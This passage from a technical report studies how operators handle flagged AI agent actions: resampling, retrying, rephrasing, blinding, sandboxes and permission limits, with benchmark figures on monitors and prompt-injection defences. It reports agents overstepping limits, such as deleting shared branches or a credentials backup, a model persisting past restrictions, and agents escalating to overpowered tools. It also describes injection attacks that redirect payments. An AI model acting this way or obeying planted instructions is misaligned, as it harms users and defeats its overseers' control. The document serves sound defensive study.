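# Resampling, rephrasing, blinding and restricted affordances for suspect AI outputs: how much work they save and what they cost

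## Four ways to handle a suspect output, and how to count the work saved

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a payment function or a shell that runs commands on a computer. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call). A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next call. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents, which write and maintain software. Two widely used coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

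Any of these calls can have real effects, so developers often place a monitor between a proposed call and its execution. A monitor is a model, a program or a person that judges an output before or after it takes effect. For a coding agent, the monitor used to be the user, who clicked "approve" or "deny" at each prompt. Models now do much of this checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 14 new sessions on several subscription plans have sent tool calls through an automatic classifier instead of asking the user.

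A suspect output is an answer, action or text that may be harmful, unauthorised or wrong and that no monitor has cleared. The operator (the person or company running the agent) can always discard it and end the task. That is simple, but it may waste hours of good work over an unfounded suspicion. Monitors sometimes flag acceptable outputs (false alarms) and pass unacceptable ones (misses). An operator who wants to save the work has four options: limiting what the agent can do, limiting what the agent or the monitor sees, asking the model again, and rewriting the suspect text. Their value depends on how much useful work survives and how much checking and repeating they require.

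### A request to clean up old branches

Software teams keep their code in a repository, and a branch is a separate line of work inside it. Programmers have local branches on their own machines and share remote branches on a server. Deleting a local branch affects one person, but deleting a remote one can destroy work that colleagues still need.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern matching their names and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches, so Anthropic wants its monitor to block the command.

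Blocking a suspect command does not settle what should happen to the task. Suppose the command would delete ten branches, nine of them the user's own abandoned ones and the tenth a colleague's. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each call submitted to the monitor as one action and labels it out of scope if any of its targets, the objects it affects, lies outside the set that the task permits. By that rule the whole command is out of scope, so a monitor that rightly blocks it also holds up the nine deletions the user wanted, which are the work worth saving.

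Often the request doesn't distinguish the tenth branch from the other nine. Yang and colleagues ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, including branch cleanup, and recorded 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 of these cases, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope of its tasks ambiguous, so that proportion will not carry over to ordinary use. Within the benchmark, at most 3% of requests that explicitly named their target led to an out-of-scope proposal, compared with between 34% and 63%, depending on the product, of requests that gave only a range of tickets (numbered work items).

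### Four reasons for suspicion

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the deletion of shared branches could come from any of them.

The agent may be overeager. It understands that the user wants a tidy repository, but it goes further than the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a lack of skill because an overeager agent can finish the stated task and still do damage on the way. In the paper's main example, a user casually asks for a cleanup of a folder of five files, one of which is a backup holding the only copy of a system's live credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup along with the rubbish.

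Or the agent may have meant well but mistaken a shared branch for the user's own. A third possibility is prompt injection, where an attacker has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads, and these have diverted it from the user's task to the attacker's.

The remaining reason is that a model may be pursuing an aim of its own. When Anthropic described its monitor, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. Later events have made this category harder to separate from the others. Anthropic has called Claude's actions in a set of cybersecurity incidents misaligned, while noting that the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model because it often kept trying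 when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In both accounts, the model worked on its assigned task by means that nobody had allowed. That looks closer to extreme overeagerness than to a private goal, but it is more serious than a minor overstep such as deleting an extra file.

A monitor can block an action without identifying which of the four reasons applies, and Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. The reason matters more for what happens after the block. An agent that has confused two branches can correct itself once it learns whose branch it was about to delete, but an agent influenced by planted text will still have that text in its context on the next attempt.

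### Where each measure comes in the sequence of work

Restricted affordances are limits on the agent's tools, data and permissions, set before it starts and enforced outside the model. In the branch example, the operator could give the agent credentials that cannot delete anything on the shared server, so the command would fail whatever the agent wrote. Codex works this way by default. It runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands, and it must ask before doing anything outside it.

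Blinding limits what the agent or the monitor reads. The operator withholds information that could sway the agent's behaviour or the monitor's judgement. Claude Code's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tool results. If a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, the monitor would see the request and the delete command, but not the agent's assurance that everyone had abandoned those branches. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that typically sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, with only the agent's hidden reasoning withheld.

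Once the monitor has flagged the command, the operator has three ways of going on without a person:

- Resampling means drawing a new output from the same model without telling it about the flag. The harness deletes the proposed command and runs the model again from the same point. Because models choose their words with some randomness, the new command may cover only local branches, or it may be the old command again.
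- Retrying means telling the model that its output was refused, often with the reason, and letting it try another way. The agent might then delete the local branches and ask about the rest.
- Rephrasing means having a model or a program rewrite the suspect text so that its useful content survives. Here it would strike the tenth branch from the command and let the other nine deletions run.

If none of these produces an acceptable output, the work goes to a person or stops. Claude Code and Codex also cut off an agent after too many denials.

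Real systems combine the steps. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, rewrites what the agent reads by removing suspect text. If it later refuses a call, it asks the agent to retry the call with values taken from the user's request.

Resampling and retrying are easy to confuse because both ask the model again, but only retrying changes the context. Each resample therefore has the same chance of being acceptable as the one before. If the model lacks a fact it needs, such as who owns the tenth branch, resampling a hundred times will not supply it. A retry changes the odds by changing the context, and it can also include instructions. After a denial, Codex passes the reviewer's rationale to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, to continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise to stop and ask the user.

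The content of that message makes a measurable difference. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a rule-based guardrail, compared bare denials with denials that gave the agent feedback. Agents that received no feedback often repeated the same call. With feedback, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719, and recoveries rose from a low base of 34 to 48 (5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions). The agents knew in both conditions that the guardrail had refused them, so the gain came from the feedback alone.

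### Four quantities

Claims that a measure "preserves usefulness" are hard to compare because developers count different things, such as tasks, actions or clicks. Four quantities cover most of what an operator needs.

**Completion ratio** = tasks finished with the measure in place ÷ tasks finished without it

A completion ratio of 0.9 means that one task in ten has been lost, but the ratio depends on what counts as finished. Ji and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes the wrong branch has "done something", and that one that force-deletes a protected branch has "done the task". If such runs count as successes, a monitor that prevents them will appear to destroy work. The ratio should therefore count only tasks that ended correctly, in both the numerator and the denominator. This correction can be large. In the original runs by Yang and colleagues, only 25% of Claude Code's operations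 tasks, 34% of Codex's and 21% of Qwen Code's ended in the state given by the benchmark's reference answer. The corrected ratio can exceed 1 if the measure turns wrong endings into right ones.

**Recovery rate** = flagged outputs after which the work continues without a person ÷ all flagged outputs

The denominator of the recovery rate also depends on whether timeouts count as blocks. OpenAI reports reviewer timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show the action to be unsafe. Yang and colleagues follow the rules of the products they tested and count an action as blocked when the monitor returns no verdict. The two conventions will give different recovery rates for the same agent when the monitor is slow.

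**Monitoring overhead** = cost of checking ÷ cost of the work being checked

Checking takes computing and human time, and it delays the work. These can be added into one figure only if the operator puts a price on each. Otherwise it is better to report them separately, since a check that uses almost no computing can still hold up an agent for hours while it waits for a person to become available.

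**Redo cost** = number of flags × average further attempts per flag × average cost of an attempt

Redo cost is an amount rather than a ratio, measured in whatever unit the operator uses for the work. If W is the cost of the work, M the monitoring overhead and D the redo cost, the total cost is W × (1 + M) + D. Dividing this total by the number of tasks finished correctly gives the cost per finished task, which is the fairest single basis for comparing two measures.

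A measure can do well on one quantity and badly on another. In the *LEANGUARD* experiment, agents given feedback recovered from only 9.1% of denied actions but completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 68.9% for denials without feedback. The completion ratio for adding feedback was therefore 1.03, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Many tasks evidently succeeded without the denied action.

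### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Counts from a system in daily use show how far these formulas can be filled in. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent, instead of the user, approves or denies each request by Codex to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of its use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

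The recovery rate is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. This agrees with the more general statement by Trębacz and colleagues that Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases. With only seven denials, one recovery more or fewer would have made the rate 71% or 43%. The rate is also not directly comparable with the 9.1% in *LEANGUARD*, because the models and tasks were different and OpenAI's test is easier to pass. OpenAI counts any safer path that lets the work go on, while the typical recovery in *LEANGUARD* was an agent meeting a missing requirement and issuing the refused call again.

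Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. Auto-review left three interruptions, a 240-fold reduction in this snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction at roughly 200-fold. The saving in human time is probably smaller, because most of the 717 prompts that disappeared would have needed only a quick click. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. For each of the three that remain, somebody has to work out what the agent was doing and why the reviewer objected. The saving also depends on which mode the user worked in before. In Codex's Full Access mode, nothing waits for approval, so for a user switching from that mode, Auto-review adds 720 reviews and three interruptions.

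Monitoring overhead can be worked out only in part. The reviewer examined 7.2% of actions. If a review takes as much computing as an average action, monitoring adds 7.2% to the computing used, and if it takes five times as much, 36%. OpenAI tracks the added delay, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for it. Anthropic says only that its own classifier uses "a small number of extra tokens" per tool call (tokens are the fragments of text developers use to measure a model's work).

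Redoing denied work probably costs less than reviewing. There were 720 reviews and seven denials, so the two costs would be equal only if each denial led to about a hundred times the expense of one review. That could happen if a denial came late in a long task and sent the agent back to the beginning, but most denials would have to be like this. An operator with similar numbers would probably save more by making reviews cheaper or less frequent than by reducing the cost of redoing work.

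The completion ratio cannot be calculated because the snapshot counts actions without grouping them into tasks, and because there is no matching set of runs without the reviewer.

#### Denials, losses and tasks

Work is lost when the monitor blocks something the user had authorised and the agent never finds another way to do it. Some of the three stops may not fit that description. If one of them was an agent about to delete a colleague's branches, asking the user was the right result. If the four safer routes served their users as well as the original plans would have, the loss in the snapshot is between zero and three actions, depending on how many of the stops began with a false alarm. We can't tell from the counts how many did, or how many of the 713 approvals were misses. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions while flagging 0.4% of ordinary traffic.

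*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. It tests agents working for a simulated shop, where a customer presses for something the shop's policy forbids, such as a refund paid to a new gift card at an outside email address without the necessary approval. In many of the tasks, the customer eventually gives up and asks for something the policy allows. The agent succeeds only if it has made no forbidden call and the shop's final records match what the permitted actions would produce. Refusing the forbidden refund is therefore not penalized, but refusing the legitimate request that follows counts as a failure.

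A recovery rate should count a run that continues after a denial only if it continues by an acceptable route, and someone has to check the later steps to know whether it did. OpenAI found with its long-running model that every step in a sequence could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and it added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. A rate that counts every continuation would include such a run as work saved.

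The share of actions affected is also a poor guide to the share of tasks affected. Seven denials in 10,000 actions is 0.07%. If denials were independent, a session of 150 actions would have a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a session of 1,000 actions would have a 50% chance. For stops, at three in 10,000 actions, the chance in a session of 1,000 actions would be 26%. Data from a different product, Claude Code, show the same gap between the two measures. At Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10% of sessions include a denial. These calculations are simplified, because problems tend to cluster. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Codex's monitor approved 78 out-of-scope actions, and 54 of the 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. Clustering means that fewer tasks are affected than the calculations suggest, but that those affected have more to redo.

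Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and note that its ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. The operator controls the configuration. If the sandbox had allowed one more folder or routine command, some of the 720 requests would never have reached the reviewer. OpenAI advises operators who see too many mundane requests under review to adjust the sandbox's boundary before they change the reviewer.

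## Limiting what the agent can do before it starts

An operator who moves a sandbox's boundary changes how much authority the agent has. Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should hold only the authority its job needs. If the agent in the branch example has no permission to delete anything on the shared server, a mistaken deletion fails and no reviewer has to judge it. The rule blocks necessary work when the task does need the permission.

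### Four levels of permission

An operator can apply least privilege at four levels. For the branch cleanup, they might look like this:

- Which tools exist: the agent has a tool that lists branches and one that deletes local branches, but none that deletes remote ones.
- Which tools the current step may call: the agent can delete remote branches, but only after the user has confirmed a list.
- Which arguments a call may carry: the agent can delete a remote branch only if its name begins with the user's initials.
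- Which data the tools can reach: the agent's credentials open one repository and no others.

Removing a tool is easy, but it also blocks the tool's legitimate uses. A team that sometimes needs to delete remote branches could no longer use the agent for that, whereas a rule about branch names would still allow most of those deletions. However, someone has to write the rule, and it has to match the names people use.

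For ordinary software, a developer can settle these questions once, because the program has a fixed purpose. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain that an agent's proper permissions are unknown until the user states the task, and that they change with the next task. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where teams store code and discuss it. The agent only needs to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write to the page. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise argue for deciding permission at each tool call instead of granting one broad credential at the start.

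Telling a model in its prompt to use as little authority as possible is simpler than enforcing a limit, but in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) such instructions gave only limited help once tools began to fail. The paper tested eleven models on 544 tasks with no external limit on which tools they chose. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three of them more powerful than necessary. Six of the models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary faults such as connection errors made models use overpowered tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

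Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge a series of operations. Together they let through 78% of the dangerous ones. Jing counted a request for approval as letting the operation through, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The figure would be lower where a person answers these requests. Even so, the results are a good reason to enforce the limits in software that the model cannot override.

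### Claude Code's three tiers

The makers of a general coding agent cannot know their users' tasks in advance, so they have to sort actions by the harm they could do. In auto mode, Anthropic divides Claude Code's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code, run without review. So do commands that match narrow rules written by the user, for example a rule that allows a code formatter.
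2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, work handed to other agents and file changes outside the project.

The second and third tiers differ in whether the agent's actions can be reversed. Version control keeps earlier versions of a project's files, so a team can see a bad edit and undo it, though files not yet committed lack this protection. The arrangement also reduces monitoring, since routine edits never wait for the classifier.

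These tiers determine which actions need review. The classifier can approve most third-tier actions, but Anthropic has added "hard denies" for categories such as sending code or secrets to outside services. The classifier is designed never to approve these, even at the user's request, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Codex relies more on limits in the environment. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own settings. Administrators name the folders where Codex may write. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval when Codex tries an unfamiliar domain. Command rules take a command's arguments into account. One rule lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, and another lets it inspect servers. Users cannot override requirements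 that administrators set centrally.

Anthropic calls its sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A company with a security team can keep a list of permitted domains up to date, but a developer working alone may well give up.

### What a limit fitted to the task costs

Much of the evidence on the drawbacks of these limits comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It places an agent in a simulated bank, chat service, travel service or office and gives it a job such as paying a bill. In the attacked cases, the data returned by the agent's tools also contains an attacker's instruction. A program then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, and pairing them with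 attackers' goals gives 600 to 1,000 attacked cases, depending on the version.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, November 2026) used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure limits on individual functions. seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel in which a program can act only through capabilities, unforgeable references that each specify one object and what the holder may do with it. Alhindi ran the agent in its own compartment, gave each of the benchmark's functions a separate channel, and compared an agent that held capabilities for every function with one that held them only for the functions its current task needed. The kernel refused any call for which the agent had no capability. In both configurations, Alhindi gave the model, GPT-4o-mini, the full list of functions. The tests used the banking and chat suites, which have 37 tasks without an attack and 249 cases with one, and ran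 each three times.

Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had every function and in 7% when it had only the necessary ones. With this restriction, the share of tasks the agent finished without an attack fell from 68% to 58%, a completion ratio of 0.85. Under attack, the share fell from 46% to 43%.

The ten-point loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but an experiment with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real effect of that size, which amounts to about 11 of the 111 runs. Alhindi's claim in the abstract that agents "still complete their tasks" is therefore too generous. Detecting a fall from 68% to 58% four times out of five would take roughly 360 tasks in each configuration, or fewer if the same tasks were run with and without the limit. Until someone runs a larger test, 0.85 is the best estimate for this setup, though the true value could be well above or below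 it.

Part of the loss may come from a design choice that operators can avoid. Because the model was shown every function, it sometimes tried one that the task did not need, and the kernel's refusal could then make the task fail. With AgentDojo's own "tool filter", a model reads the task and picks the relevant tools, and the agent starts with only those, so it can plan without the others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that an agent with the filter finished 69.7% of tasks, against 67.1% without it, and that attacks on the filtered agent succeeded in 6.5% of cases. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten existing defences with its own, found that the filter slightly reduced task completion, from 63.5% to 61.5%. Hiding the forbidden functions is easy to try, but these tests used other task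 sets and configurations, so they don't prove that it would have prevented Alhindi's ten-point loss.

#### Why the permissions were a best case

Alhindi took the permissions from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the functions that solve each task. An operator has no such list. An operator who grants functions before knowing the task would probably grant more of them, and more attacks would get through.

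If the limits are based on too narrow a guess about what the agent will need, the agent completes less work. *Sapien* (2026) tests limits that a model writes for each task before the agent starts. Across several models, agents under these limits finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Many of the failures happened because the model writing the limits guessed wrong about data it had not seen. In one case, it required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

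Plain lists of allowed tools did better on AgentDojo, where they reduced the number of completed tasks by zero to two. But on a second benchmark, with 20 tasks, they did worse than *Sapien*'s detailed rules with every model but one, where the two tied. A plausible reason is that a list must allow or exclude a tool entirely, while a rule about the tool's arguments can allow just its harmless uses.

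#### Why some attacks still succeeded

The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls to functions outside the agent's permissions. Every successful attack used functions that the user's task required. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had because it needed to pay a bill. Its permission to send money did not restrict who could receive it.

*ToolFence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some require at least one tool that the task does not, and a well-chosen list of allowed functions stops them. Others use the task's own tools but change a sensitive argument, such as the recipient, the amount or the file path. Removing the tool would stop those attacks too, but the agent could no longer do the task, so the operator has to limit the arguments.

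The attack figures also come from an old, small model. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, prompt injections succeeded against its latest models in 0.09% of attempts on average, even with permission checks switched off, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% with full access. Limits prevent fewer attacks than Alhindi's numbers suggest when a model already resists most injections, but they still reduce the damage from mistakes and overeager actions, which AgentDojo does not measure.

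### Separating the proposal from the approval

Banks and accounting departments have long used separation of duties, under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Alhindi applies it in a simulated accounts department, where one agent can approve a payment and another can make it. Jing builds a system around the idea, with four separate roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once.

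Jing tested successive versions of the system on 313 cases, including 54 legitimate operations and 117 workable attempts to slip a forbidden command past the gate. With direct execution, 98.3% of the attempts succeeded. A simple gate that examined the command's text reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox, with nothing else changed, reduced it to 7.7%. This last drop therefore came from an ordinary restriction on affordances, not from the division of roles.

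The final system refused 6 of the 54 legitimate operations (11.1%), and the policy gate caused none of these refusals. The gate allowed work in the project folder and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so operations that the gate had approved failed when the executor tried to run them. An operator could remove many of these false alarms by making the two boundaries match, without undermining the purpose of either layer. With only 54 legitimate cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 22%. This rate cannot be converted into a completion ratio, because it counts individual operations and Jing's benchmark did not let an agent try another route after a refusal.

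#### Limits on combinations, with and without a person

An agent may need to read confidential files and to send email, but its operator may not want it to do both in one session. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds limits on such combinations. Software outside the model records the types of action the agent has taken and blocks any new action that would complete a forbidden pair or sequence. It also checks each action against a statement of the task's purpose, written before the session starts, and requires approval for high-impact actions.

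Muruaga measured the drop in finished user tasks on 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share finished fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. The results for the four suites imply a baseline of about 84%, so the completion ratios are 0.83 and 0.90. Approval recovered a little over a third of the lost tasks. The simulation leaves out the time real approvers take and their occasional refusals. All 949 cases contained an attack, so the loss in ordinary work could differ.

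Strict limits lowered scores by 18.8 points in the banking suite, where tasks often consist of actions that a cautious policy restricts, but by only 4.0 points in the travel suite. With approval, the travel loss disappeared.

To test the protection, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had obeyed it. The success rate of attempts to send data or money out fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the suite, to zero. Attacks still succeeded in 18 of 609 cases. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, for example creating a calendar event when the user had asked for calendar work. In the other four, the policy was missing the forbidden pair that would have blocked the attack. The checks took less than a millisecond, but whoever writes the policy has to think of every dangerous combination. On another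 benchmark, leaving out a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

### CaMeL and its two completion figures

CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages, but it cannot call tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block, for example, a payment whose recipient came from an email. CaMeL therefore limits the agent's steps as well as the arguments and data used in them.

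Reports differ widely on how many tasks agents can still complete under CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the results of CaMeL's developers for AgentDojo's four suites. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 62.5% of tasks in banking, 81.4% in the office suite, 68.6% in chat and 74.3% in travel, or about 76% overall when weighted by the number of trials. When Wen and colleagues reran the test with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30.0% of tasks, against 63.5% for the same model without a defence, a completion ratio of 0.47. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result from another rerun, 29 of 97 tasks, so the low figure does not come from only one laboratory.

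The two figures probably describe different conditions. The paper's percentages correspond to whole numbers of attacked trials. For example, one model's 52.8% in banking is 76 of 144 trials, whereas 52.8% of the suite's 16 tasks is not a whole number. The matching figure from Wen and colleagues, for runs under attack, is 33.4%. Using that figure narrows the gap slightly but leaves more than 40 points to explain.

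Some of CaMeL's task failures come from the model it runs on. In the CaMeL paper's own tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it finished only 45% of tasks overall and 1.4% of travel tasks. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a working program before seeing any data, which is harder than reacting to one result at a time. A small model such as GPT-4o-mini is likely to fail at this more often.

The program's author also needs to know in advance what form each tool's output will take, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to get reasonable results, and notes that the original evaluation added them too. Writing them is a modest amount of work and only has to be done once. A rerun without them would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

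CaMeL's policy checks also stop it from finishing many tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking suite with the checks on and off. With them on, it finished 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as without them, and no attack succeeded. Few attacks succeeded with the checks off either. With one model, they succeeded in 3 of the 141 runs in which the planned program could have carried out the attack. Some of the lost tasks would stay lost even with better engineering. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the account number has to come from the file, and a policy that treats every file as untrusted has to block the payment.

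Garby and colleagues address this problem in their own agent by letting its plan declare, before the agent reads the file, that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose. The agent could still complete roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved a request to pay whatever a file said to pay. An operator could also refer such cases to the user.

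CaMeL suits work whose steps are clear from the request. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, and attributes it to tasks that develop beyond the user's first message. CaMeL also takes more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer's screen added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, nearly tripling the total.

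The table lists the AgentDojo results for which a completion ratio can be calculated. The rows use different models and cases, so only rows from the same source are closely comparable.

| Limit | Source | Attack success, without → with | Tasks finished, without → with | Completion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions fitted to each task | Alhindi | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% | 0.85 |
| Tools chosen by a model | Wen and colleagues | 31% → 8% | 64% → 62% | 0.97 |
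| CaMeL | Wen and colleagues | 31% → 0% | 64% → 30% | 0.47 |
| Combinations, strict | Muruaga | data or money sent out: 75–100% → 0% | 84% → 70% | 0.83 |
| Combinations, simulated approval | Muruaga | not measured separately | 84% → 76% | 0.90 |

In the rerun by Wen and colleagues, restricting the agent to a simple list of tools stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks with almost no lost work. CaMeL stopped the rest, but half the tasks were lost. Most operators should start with the list and reserve CaMeL for agents that handle money or secrets.

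### When users remove the limits

All these figures assume that the limits stay in place. In daily use, people who find them too tight often take them down.

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent writes. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly half or about a quarter of users had in effect allowed any shell command. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive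 sessions began with permission checks off.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, and others switched to Full Access mode. The actions awaiting approval were often mundane, such as simple scripts and network requests, and the interruptions made long background sessions impossible.

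A strict limit that people switch off can protect less than a looser one they leave on. If a limit cuts attack success from 48% to 7%, as in Alhindi's experiment, but people switch it off in a quarter of sessions, the average success rate is 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 7%, or about 17%. A looser limit that let 12% of attacks through but stayed on in every session would do better. Real attack rates will differ, but a looser limit will still protect more whenever enough people switch off the strict one.

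Both companies responded by replacing most of the prompts with automatic review. Claude Code suspends the broadest rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the user changes mode. Those rules would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of the prompts and tempted to bypass the checks entirely.

### Drawing the limits

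An operator can build the limits from the work outwards:

1. Collect a sample of real tasks and run them in a test copy of the environment, logging every tool, folder, domain and credential that the successful runs use. This is the nearest substitute for the reference solutions that Alhindi had.
2. Allow reading and reversible edits within the project, and leave out whatever no successful run needed. Reading secrets or customer records deserves its own decision, since nobody can undo a leak.
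3. For each remaining tool that can pay, send, publish or delete, limit the arguments. A payment tool might accept only registered suppliers, and a deletion tool only branches that the user created.
4. List the combinations that would do harm although each part is acceptable, such as reading customer records and then posting to an outside site.
5. Check that all the layers draw the same boundary. If the policy allows a folder, the sandbox should too.
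6. Show the agent only the tools it can use, and describe the limits on them.
7. Send unusual but legitimate requests to a reviewer instead of refusing them outright, and keep absolute refusals for actions that nobody should take in this setting.
8. Run the sample again with and without the limits, count the tasks that end correctly, and repeat the test when the work or the model changes.

Operators can then use the logs to decide which restrictions to adjust. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts and which settings still need tuning. If a reviewer approves almost every request of one harmless kind, the boundary is too tight for those requests. Refusals that cluster on one folder or domain also suggest a boundary that is too tight, as do failures on tasks that contain no attack. New blanket rules and sessions started in bypass mode are later and more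 serious signs, because by then people have stopped waiting for the operator to fix the problem.

Permissions that are too loose are harder to notice, because the system doesn't refuse actions inside the boundary. The operator has to look for permissions that no successful task has used for weeks, rules that allow an entire interpreter, and incidents in which every step was allowed. Test attacks can also reveal loose permissions. If an attack succeeds using only the tools the task needs, the tool list may be right but the allowed arguments too broad. A log with no refusals could mean that the boundary is well drawn or that it is so wide the agent never reaches it.

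The same system can be too strict in one place and too loose in another. Jing's final version refused 11.1% of legitimate operations and let through 7.7% of the attempts to evade it. Loosening the whole sandbox would have reduced the refusals but probably let more evasion attempts through, whereas matching the two lists of writable folders addresses the cause of the refusals.

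## Deciding what the agent and the monitor may see

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, so hopes for the drug cannot influence the symptoms patients report or the scores doctors give. Physicists sometimes add a secret offset to their data and remove it only after they have settled how to analyse it, so that nobody can steer the analysis towards the expected answer, even unconsciously. In both fields, people give up information because they expect it to distort their judgement more than it would help.

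Operators of AI agents can withhold information from the monitor or from the agent. Blinding the monitor keeps persuasive or planted text from swaying its verdict on an action, but the monitor may then block good work or pass bad work because it lacks a fact. Blinding the agent keeps planted text away from the model that holds the permissions. This matters because the attacks that still succeeded under Alhindi's permission limits all used functions the task needed. However, a blinded agent may be unable to do the task at all.

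### What Claude Code's monitor reads

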